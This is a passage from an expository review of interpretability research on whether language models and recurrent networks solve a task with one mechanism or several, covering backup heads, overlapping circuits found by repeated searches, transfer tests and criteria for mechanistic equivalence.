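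Some of that 70% came from late multilayer perceptrons, not from other heads taking over. These perceptrons tend to lower the top answer's score, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has contributed less. Suppose the top answer gets 10 units from most of the network and 4 from one attention layer, and a late perceptron then removes half of the total, leaving 7. Without the attention layer, the perceptron removes half of 10, leaving 5. The output drops by 2 units instead of 4, although no other part has learned to do the missing layer's job. McGrath and colleagues found that this effect accounted for almost all the compensation for layer 23 (of 32).

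The same thing happens in the name task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 mainly lowers the score of a token that earlier components already predict and that appears in the text. With the name movers gone, it has less to suppress. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the compensation. Only the backup heads look like a second way to produce the answer. The name movers' output normally draws these heads' attention away from the names, and once it disappears they attend to the names and copy them.

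Counteraction between layers may be more common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream, even in ordinary runs with no ablation. The cosine similarity between neighboring contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction. GPT-2 did not show this pattern. In models that do, removing a layer probably also removes the correction, so a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that another component took over as a backup.

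### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Ablation finds alternatives only by damaging the model. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues instead used networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and return true or false. They then searched for explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and tested them against the field's standard criteria.

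The researchers found more than one valid explanation at every stage. When they started with the network, several circuits reproduced its behavior without error, and each circuit had several valid interpretations as logic gates. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several matched its activity perfectly, and a single algorithm could match more than one place in the network.

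One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, a neuron's output might be high only when both its inputs are high. If high means "true", the neuron computes AND. If low means "true", the same neuron computes OR, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up with similar networks, reports that larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway while their circuits became more redundant, so the number of circuits can differ from the number of mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) similarly report circuits that differ in structure but not in function.

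A Boolean function of two inputs has only four cases, which helps explain why many small circuits get all of them right. A language task has far more possible inputs, which could rule out most accidental solutions.

### A search that avoids earlier circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Xi Chen, Mingyu Jin and colleagues looked for multiple circuits for the same task in GPT-2 Small. They wanted to challenge what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that each task has a unique or nearly unique mechanism in the model. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Each edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one, and their figures imply about 32,500 edges.

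Most of their experiments concern sheaves. A sheaf is a circuit that still performs the task when every edge outside it is set to zero. Most circuit tests are less strict because they replace the outside activity with an average or with activity from another sentence, which preserves much of the original information.

The search gives each edge *e* an adjustable number *l_e*, which a function σ converts into a value between 0 (drop the edge) and 1 (keep it). It then adjusts all these numbers to make the following sum as small as possible:

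L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The fidelity term is low when the sheaf gives the right answers, and the sparsity term is low when it has few edges. The completeness term is low when the rest of the model fails without the sheaf. The λs set how much each term counts. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term,

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e),

where *E* is the set of all edges and *R* the set of edges in a sheaf they had already found. Every edge costs something under the sparsity term, but an edge in *R* costs extra. The search will therefore reuse an old edge only if it helps enough to justify the higher price.

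For the name task, this produced two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name 100% of the time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, so the overlap is about double the chance level but still very small. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points also reached 100% accuracy but overlapped by 18.5%. A researcher who only searched without the penalty could mistake that overlap for evidence that both runs were converging on one true circuit.

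The overlap is much larger for nodes than for edges. The two sheaves contain 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, and 64.2% of the nodes found in either sheaf are in both. So the sheaves mostly use the same components but connect them differently. Chen and colleagues note that their method does not optimize for using fewer nodes. The shared edges are mostly in the early layers, with very few in the middle and late ones.

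Another of their results is harder to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. When they removed either sheaf from the model, the remainder scored about 46%, roughly chance. Almost all of the second sheaf lies outside the first, so removing the first leaves the second nearly intact. If the second sheaf could do the task independently, it should have kept the model working, as B did in context 1 of the A/B example when the experimenter removed A. Either the 96 shared edges include something both sheaves need, or the second sheaf works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The completeness term makes such a low score more likely, because it steers the search towards sheaves the model can't do the task without.

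### Twenty runs, other tasks and other methods

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they covered 7,382 edges, of which 11 (0.15%) appeared in every sheaf. In 20 runs without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core.

That ratio is bound to fall as runs accumulate, because each new run can only remove edges from the shared set and add edges to the total. A better comparison is with random sheaves of the same size. Three of those would share fewer than one edge on average, whereas all 20 sheaves from the search share 11. The shared set reached 11 edges at the sixteenth run and did not shrink in the last four. Twenty random sheaves would also have covered about 14,000 edges, nearly twice the actual total. Although the search can find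 many different sheaves, it repeatedly selects edges from a preferred part of the network.

The two-sheaf result also holds on other tasks. Most of these test grammar, and one uses computer code. In the table, overlap is the number of edges or nodes found in both sheaves divided by the number found in at least one.

| Task | Example of the choice | Accuracy of the two sheaves | Edge overlap with penalty | Edge overlap without penalty | Node overlap with penalty |
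|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "Mary" or "John" | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| Gender agreement | "Margaret is describing" herself or himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| Number agreement | "Ruth wasn't discussing" herself or themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Noun agreement | "This woman sees these" eyes or eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
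| Code documentation | Which parameter of a function comes next | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

Edge overlaps were between 5.1% and 7.5% for three variants of noun agreement and a broader grammar set. In Pythia-160M, 20 sheaves for the name task shared 39 of 11,470 edges. These sheaves averaged only 80% accuracy, so they are weaker evidence that each sheaf can do the task.

The instability appears with more than one search method. ACDC goes through the edges in order and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. Chen and colleagues got different circuits when they changed the order of the heads within a layer, which is arbitrary. Another method, EAP, estimates the importance of each edge from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Its circuits changed when the researchers swapped only the names in the sentences. But EAP's circuits performed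 relatively poorly, so they may differ because the estimates are bad.

Results from a third method, Edge Pruning, suggest that how much the circuits vary depends on how the researcher defines the behavior. When circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. When they only had to get the name task right, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the stricter goal keeps edges that help match the overall output but are irrelevant to the task. Choosing between two names may also be such a loose requirement that many circuits can meet it, including some that have little to do with how the model normally chooses.

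### Why many subsets might give one answer

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units to the score of the right answer. The pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 each add 7 units, and no two pairs share an edge. Such coincidences become more numerous as the number of edges grows.

Their proof assumes that each edge has a fixed effect on the output and that the effects simply add up. A circuit then corresponds to a sum of edge effects. To compare two circuits on a whole task, one has to compare *D* numbers, at least one for every prompt. If no edge contributes more than *B* to any of these numbers, a circuit of *s* edges gives sums between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into bins of width δ yields at most

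K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

combinations of bins, where the brackets mean rounding up. If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must land in the same one, and their outputs differ by no more than δ. With enough circuits per combination, some such pair must also have little overlap. Small differences in output do not change the answer as long as the model prefers its top choice by a sufficient margin.

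The proof counts one edge for each head and each multilayer perceptron, so GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. Since *K* is at least 2^*D*, the argument can guarantee a match only when *D*, the number of numbers to compare, is less than 156. The experiments use a finer graph with many more edges, which allows more coincidental matches, but they also use many prompts.

A more basic problem is that two circuits in the same bin agree with each other but could both be wrong. The proof assumes that pruned circuits stay close to the full model, which is much of what it needs to show. It also assumes that removing some edges doesn't change the effects of the others. That is doubtful when a sheaf drops about 97% of the edges, because what a head attends to depends on the output of earlier components. The argument makes multiple circuits plausible, but the evidence for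 them has to come from the experiments.

### The three-edge sheaf

Chen and colleagues tested whether the 11 edges common to all 20 runs could still be the essential mechanism, with the rest optional. The 11 edges scored over 90% on their own, and an exhaustive search among them found a sheaf of just three edges that scored 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the input to the multilayer perceptron in layer 0, then to head 10.7, and then to the output. The researchers then removed these edges from the full model.

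| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable. The table supports this for single edges but not for the group of three, because the model fails once it loses two of them. The ten-component example in the discussion of brain lesions gave the same pattern, although none of its components could substitute for another.

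The pattern is also strange for a chain. If these edges mattered only as a single route from input to output, cutting any one would block the route and cutting a second would change nothing. Each edge must therefore matter in some other way too, for instance because other components also read from the perceptron in layer 0. The score of 31% also needs explaining, because a model that had merely lost the ability would score about 50% by chance, but this one favors the wrong name more than two-thirds of the time.

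Other results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the full task depends on a small core. The three edges appear in the sheaves from all 20 runs. When the team removed them from those sheaves, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When the team banned them from the start, the search found no sheaf that scored above 80%. This dependence could also explain why the model failed without either of the original two sheaves, if both contain the core. The sheaves therefore seem to be variations around a shared core rather than independent mechanisms.

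Chen and colleagues reply that the core is indispensable only when the task mixes sentences where the right answer is the first name ("Mary and John ... John gave") with sentences where it is the second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). They searched on each kind separately with the core banned and again found sparse circuits that performed well, so neither kind requires the core. But each kind alone is an easier task, since a circuit that always outputs the first name will be right on every sentence of the first kind without detecting which name is repeated. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small uses partly different heads for the two orders, so circuits specific to one order may well be real. Such circuits would be evidence that the model handles the two orders differently, not that it has two circuits that can each do the whole task.

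### What head 10.7 does in the intact model

The core unexpectedly runs through head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. McDougall and colleagues examined the same route from the layer-0 perceptron through the head to the output. They calculated the effect of attending to each token and found that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. On a normal sentence, the name movers favor "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer.

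A route that normally works against the right answer scores 86.7% when it runs alone, probably because the sheaf gives the head information about what to copy or suppress but none about where to attend. Where a head attends depends on the attention score x_dᵀ Ω x_s. If both vectors are zero, this score is the same for every position and the head spreads its attention evenly. The example sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma. "John" appears twice and gets 2/14 of the attention, while "Mary" gets 1/14. If full attention to a name lowers that name's score by *c*, then "John" loses 2c/14 and "Mary" loses only c/14, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score.

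On this account, the sheaf solves the task by penalizing each name according to how often it appears. It would make mistakes when the head suppresses one name much more strongly than another, which fits a score below 100%. One could easily test this explanation with sentences that mention both names twice before the blank, on which the sheaf should do little better than guess. Wang and colleagues gave the full model such sentences, and it still preferred the right name about 77% of the time.

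### The objection to zeros

If this account is right, the three-edge sheaf is a working circuit that the intact model does not use in that form, because switching off the other edges changed the head's behavior from suppressing the favored name to counting names. The larger sheaves could have the same problem. Each reaches its score with about 97% of the edges set to zero, which never happens in normal use. The search may therefore be building new circuits from the model's parts instead of finding ones the model already uses.

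Wang and colleagues had used averages instead of zeros for a related reason. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activity of earlier ones. The choice of replacement can change how faithful a circuit appears. The post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* describes a circuit whose faithfulness rose dramatically when the writers replaced activity outside the circuit with averages instead of activity from other prompts. In the discussion of that post, a commenter argued that zeros are right for studying how to reproduce a behavior from scratch, and one of the writers agreed that "the ablation determines the task." A sheaf is therefore evidence about which components are sufficient to produce a behavior.

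Chen and colleagues defend setting everything outside a circuit to zero because the alternatives leave too much information in place. If the rest of the model carries activity from another sentence, the circuit may use that activity, and such circuits typically fail when run alone. Chen and colleagues also maintain that their sheaves, unlike backup heads, are already active when the model runs normally. But a high score in isolation does not show that, since a dormant backup could also score highly.

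Chen and colleagues' results with other methods are better evidence that low overlap is not just a product of zeros, though zeros may exaggerate it. Edge Pruning fills the removed edges with activity from altered sentences or with averages, and its circuits overlapped by as little as 6.4% and averaged 98.7% accuracy. With ACDC, the circuits from different orderings shared 29% of their combined edges when the researchers used activity from other sentences, and 4% when they used zeros. As the researchers acknowledge, the Edge Pruning circuits are less independent than the sheaves, because activity from outside the circuit may help produce the result. The sheaves can run without that help, but only in a more artificial state.

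## When do two circuits count as two mechanisms?

A circuit search returns a list of edges, and two lists can differ even when both circuits compute the same thing. Suppose one head finds the right name and two later components each pass it on to the output. The smallest working circuit needs only one of those two components, and a slight change in the prompts may change which one the search keeps. Two searches would then return different circuits, although the model found the name in the same way both times. A researcher needs evidence about what the circuits do, some of which can come from transfer tests, before calling them two mechanisms.

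### Common words and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran such tests in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, copying, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers could change the words without changing the task. They formed four bands of 703 words each, according to how often the words occur in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. In four conditions, all words in a prompt came from the same band. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency.

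They applied ACDC, the search that deletes edges one at a time, to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Running it on three fresh samples of prompts for each condition and model produced 75 circuits. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its circuits are harder to interpret.

In the largest model, most of the variation in circuit edges came from repeating the search on fresh prompts, and word frequency added little. Two circuits for the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Only 15.4% of the edges found in any circuit appeared in all five conditions. A researcher who compared only the edges might mistake this variation for a difference in how the models process rare and common words.

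The researchers then tested what the band-specific edges do. They started with a core of edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found only in band *b*, and measured how much accuracy rose. If Δ_b is the rise on band *b* itself and Δ_{b→b′} the rise on another condition *b′*, the transfer efficiency is

TE(b) = (average of Δ_{b→b′} over all b′ ≠ b) / Δ_b.

The score would be 0 if edges helped only their own band and 1 if they helped all bands equally. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 elsewhere, for a score of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest score, 0.81.

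The common core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. This could happen even if the conditions share a mechanism, because few edges will appear in every condition if each search chooses among interchangeable routes. When the researchers kept every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, these edges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all models above 70 million parameters.

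In another experiment, they took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from one band. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the bands store the answer in the same form there, but the model could still have reached it in different ways.

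Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Results from a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", fit that explanation. There, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Band-specific edges again transferred well, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99.

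The results also depend on which connections an experimenter leaves active when testing a circuit. If a circuit contains only the edge from head X to head Y, a strict test preserves only that connection. Most studies preserve all of X's outgoing connections, including those to components the search rejected. In the largest model, the core common to all conditions had an accuracy of 12% under the strict test, and keeping whole components raised this by 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. Keeping whole components can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

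### A task with two known rules

High transfer would mean little if the tests could never detect two mechanisms. To test whether they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and answer with the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorized in training.

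Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the multilayer perceptrons in those layers impaired the memorized answers but not copying. After finding this double dissociation, the researchers ran the same circuit search as before. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, and circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06).

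So the tests can detect two mechanisms that rely on different types of component. That is an easy case, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not show whether the tests would work on competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model. They list other limits too. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, and did not look at features inside a component. Their circuits do not specify the token position at which an edge matters, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and the test would not detect the difference.

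A small effect of frequency may also remain. Band-specific edges in the copying task raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on their own band than on the others. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the activity outside the circuit with zeros. They attribute it to their usual method, which fills in activity from altered prompts. However, the larger models could barely do the task with zeros, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

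The researchers conclude that the search is unstable and that many different small circuits can capture the same computation. They are more cautious about whether the model itself contains independent pathways, which would be degeneracy in the full sense. Their results are compatible with such degeneracy, but they think only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence for it.

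### Circuits that fail on a variant of their task

Changing the form of a task, and not just its words, gives different results. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. Sequence completion is close to the copying task above. In entity binding, a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what box D holds.

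They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some changed the complexity, such as three names instead of two. Others changed the grammar, for instance from active to passive, or the subject matter, for instance from names to single letters. For each variant they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They scored a circuit *C* by its faithfulness,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

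where *m* is the logit difference, *G* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Transfer from variant *i* to variant *j* failed if the circuit for *i* scored lower on *j* than *j*'s own circuit did, by more than a margin for chance.

The table counts the results for 136 pairs of variants across the three models.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
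|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

All nine pairs transferred in both directions on sequence completion, so the two studies' results match on their most similar tasks. Copying may have one main mechanism in these models, while finding the right name or the right box has more than one.

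The 86 one-way pairs are hard to classify. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. A difference in circuit size might explain the asymmetry in the Pythia models, but it does not here, because these circuits all contained 5% of their model's edges. A harder variant could still need steps that an easier one does not. A circuit for three names would then also work for two, and the model would have one mechanism that it sometimes uses only in part. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but the margin for chance came from resampling the test prompts, so it does not cover differences that can arise from repeating the search.

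Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to transfer. Pairs that transferred in both directions shared a median of 54% of their combined edges, compared with 55% for pairs that transferred in one direction and 45% for pairs that transferred in neither. In some cases, there was no clear boundary between circuits. For example, Qwen's circuits for entity binding changed gradually with the position of the box in the prompt. Circuits for neighboring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined edges, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The number of mechanisms across these eight positions therefore depends on the chosen cutoff.

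Rai and colleagues also found that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. When they searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. This circuit shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who saw only the two high scores would have no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

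To fix this, they estimate how much each edge contributes on each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and then find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that had failed both ways, the grouping separated 100% of the prompts about names and 87% to 99% of those about boxes by variant, without using variant labels. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from a random split.

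Franco and colleagues traced each sentence's circuit in one run of the model, without swapping any activity, and the circuits fell into clusters by name order or wording. The same copying head received different signals in different clusters, so two circuits can share a component and still differ in what it responds to. Circuits with different edges can also do the same job. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, though, Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one cluster work on sentences from another. Rai and colleagues' results on the same task make separate mechanisms more plausible, but they did not test these clusters.

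### Paths that each find part of the answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One gives a rough estimate of 92, and the other gives the last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. The estimate therefore only needs to be less than 5 away from the true sum.

The rough-estimate path and the last-digit path compute different things, so they should fail differently. Without the rough estimate, the model should still give a number that ends in 5, and without the last-digit path, it should give a number close to 92. By that test they are two mechanisms, one for size and one for the last digit. But neither produces the sum on its own, so if the behavior is addition, they are two parts of one mechanism.

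*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) lists a third contribution to addition, which gives the last two digits as 95. If this came from an independent path, that path would almost be enough by itself, because two numbers below 100 whose sum ends in 95 can only add up to 95 or 195. If it combines the other two results, it is only a later step. Addition would be close to degenerate only in the first case, but a correct answer is compatible with both.

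Another of their examples is a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, as a clock's does after 12. It represents numbers as angles on a circle and gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over five frequencies *k*. The right answer gets the maximum of 1 at every frequency. At any single frequency, some wrong answer gets cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so even a small error could change the result. Because the near misses differ between frequencies, adding the scores makes the right answer stand out. Each frequency is enough by itself in principle, but in practice the network needs several. One could describe this as five mechanisms or as one mechanism that runs five times.

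Beckmann and Queloz conclude from such cases that a language model is a "motley mix of mechanisms". Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model acquires, so it ends up with many of very different quality for each task. These run in parallel, sometimes helping and sometimes hindering one another, apparently without central control. Beckmann and Queloz infer that even wide success on a task cannot show whether a model relies on a general principle or on many shallow rules, and that a worse mechanism may override a sound one.

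Their evidence for variety is stronger than their evidence for degeneracy, since many of their examples involve paths that work together. Syllogisms are a closer example of degeneracy. Researchers have identified a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, and other mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible. Both make the model more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being fruits. When the premises are implausible, they have opposing effects, and the model becomes less likely to accept an equally valid argument. The mechanisms thus have the same effect in some conditions and different effects in others, as the definition of degeneracy requires.

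A model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello may be another case. It represents the board internally, and when researchers alter that representation, the predicted moves change to match. The model seems to rely on this representation less near the end of a game. The researchers suspect that it switches to simpler rules then, but this is unconfirmed.

### Networks that agree in training and diverge later

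Comparing separately trained networks raises the same problem of sameness, though it cannot show that any one network has several mechanisms. Much of this work uses recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of it in a hidden state *h*. At each step the network computes

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b),

where x_t is the current input and training sets the weights W_h and W_x and the constants *b*. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, a 2021 paper, reports that networks with identical training settings, and the same output during training, can reach qualitatively different solutions. It likens this to multiple realization.

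Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured these differences and studied what affects them. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering the latest signal on several channels or comparing two pulses separated by a delay. The networks in each group of 50 started from different random weights and trained until they reached a similarly low error. The researchers use "solution degeneracy" to mean how much the networks in a group differ, and they measured it in three ways.

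For the weights, they took the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices,

d(W₁, W₂) = min_P ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖,

where *P* renumbers the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, because the numbering is arbitrary. For the dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to the way each network's activity changes from one moment to the next, and compared these rules after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other. For behavior, they made the test sequences or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

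| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularization | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal representations from their random starting point. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary also titled *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare a network with little feature learning to a student who plugs numbers into a memorized formula. The result for network size holds when feature learning stays constant. Widening a network without controlling for this tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike. Regularization here means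 a penalty that pushes many weights to zero or makes the weight matrix simpler.

Harder tasks thus made the networks' weights less alike but their activity over time more alike. This is likely because fewer computations can solve a hard task, and each network has to move further from its random starting weights to reach one. Someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the networks' solutions had become more diverse.

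Similar dynamics did not guarantee similar behavior either. With stronger feature learning, the networks' activity on the training task became more alike, but their errors on longer inputs became more varied. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the training examples, and they leave the link between dynamics and behavior as an open problem. Two networks that agree on familiar inputs may therefore disagree on others.

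*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search for different solutions. The method penalizes a new network if its activity is a linear function of the activity in earlier networks, much as Chen and colleagues penalized edges from earlier sheaves. Standard training tends to produce networks that store information in stable or slowly changing states. The alternative networks stored it in continually changing activity, and they sometimes performed better in difficult new conditions. These differences in storage and in performance outside training are stronger evidence of a different mechanism than a distance between weights.

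Some parts of a solution may also vary less than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and calls this degeneracy. But the group of neurons behind the theta rhythm stayed largely independent of the other groups across training runs.

### A criterion for sameness

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general criterion for when two models work in the same way. They define an interpretation as a high-level account of how a model does a task, such as "sort the numbers, then check the list", and an implementation as any network that the account correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In practice they allow approximate equivalence, where every implementation of either interpretation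 is within a small distance ε of some implementation of the other.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They take a model and alter components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. In each round their algorithm draws two such variants of both models. It then checks, for each model, whether a variant's internal activity is closer to that of its sibling than to that of a variant of the other model. If *s* is the average number of times per round that the sibling is closer, from 0 to 2, the score is

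congruity = 1 − |s − 1|.

If the sibling is always closer, *s* is 2 and the congruity is 0, so the models are easy to tell apart. If the sibling is closer only half the time, *s* is 1 and the congruity is 1. The method doesn't require anyone to write down the interpretation.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six solutions into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Variants of the same solution had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

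They then applied the method to indirect object identification, where earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although some individual pairs from different families scored higher than expected. The method requires knowing the circuit, because it creates variants of a model by altering everything outside the circuit. This is a weakness for GPT-2 Small, because Wang and colleagues' completeness test showed that their circuit left out parts that can do much of the task. Altering those parts could change how the model works, and the variants would then not all share one interpretation.

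The criterion also requires choosing how much detail an interpretation includes. If it specifies every variable and weight in the circuit, it has only one implementation, and any change produces a different mechanism. If it specifies only which output goes with which input, every circuit that gives the right outputs is an implementation, and all of them count as the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva show that useful comparisons need a level between these extremes, and they build the choice of level into their definition. In their experiment, "sort the list and check it" describes all four sorting solutions, but an interpretation that also states how the sorting works distinguishes them.

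The number of circuits a search returns doesn't tell us how many mechanisms a model has. Even the tiny networks studied by Méloux and colleagues had several valid circuits, each with several valid interpretations. A researcher who wants to predict how a model will respond to new inputs or to an ablation needs enough detail to capture the differences that would change those responses. By that standard, the copying circuits in Pythia look like one mechanism on the evidence so far, even though their edges differ. Each of the seven pairs of circuits that failed on each other's variants is a better candidate for two mechanisms.

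## How far do different behaviors use the same parts?

The same attention head may help a model add numbers and answer science questions. An observer then can't tell which task the model is doing just by seeing that the head is active, and removing the head to stop one behavior may damage another. Anyone who monitors or corrects a model therefore needs to know how much its behaviors share parts, as well as how many mechanisms each behavior has.

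### From an active region to a mental process

Brain imaging has the same problem. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. But learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so an active amygdala doesn't prove that a person is afraid. This example comes from *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 guide to one brain imaging method.

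The step from an active region to a mental process is known as reverse inference. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), points out that it is not logically valid, because other processes may activate the same region. It can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. If *X* is the process and *Z* is activity in the region, then

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)].

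Poldrack applied this to Broca's area and language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A cube 20 millimeters wide in Broca's area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there raises the odds that a task involves language by a factor of 2.3, which is conventionally considered weak evidence. A researcher who thought there was a 50% chance that the task involved language should raise that to 69% after seeing the activity, and one who started at 10% should raise it to about 20%.

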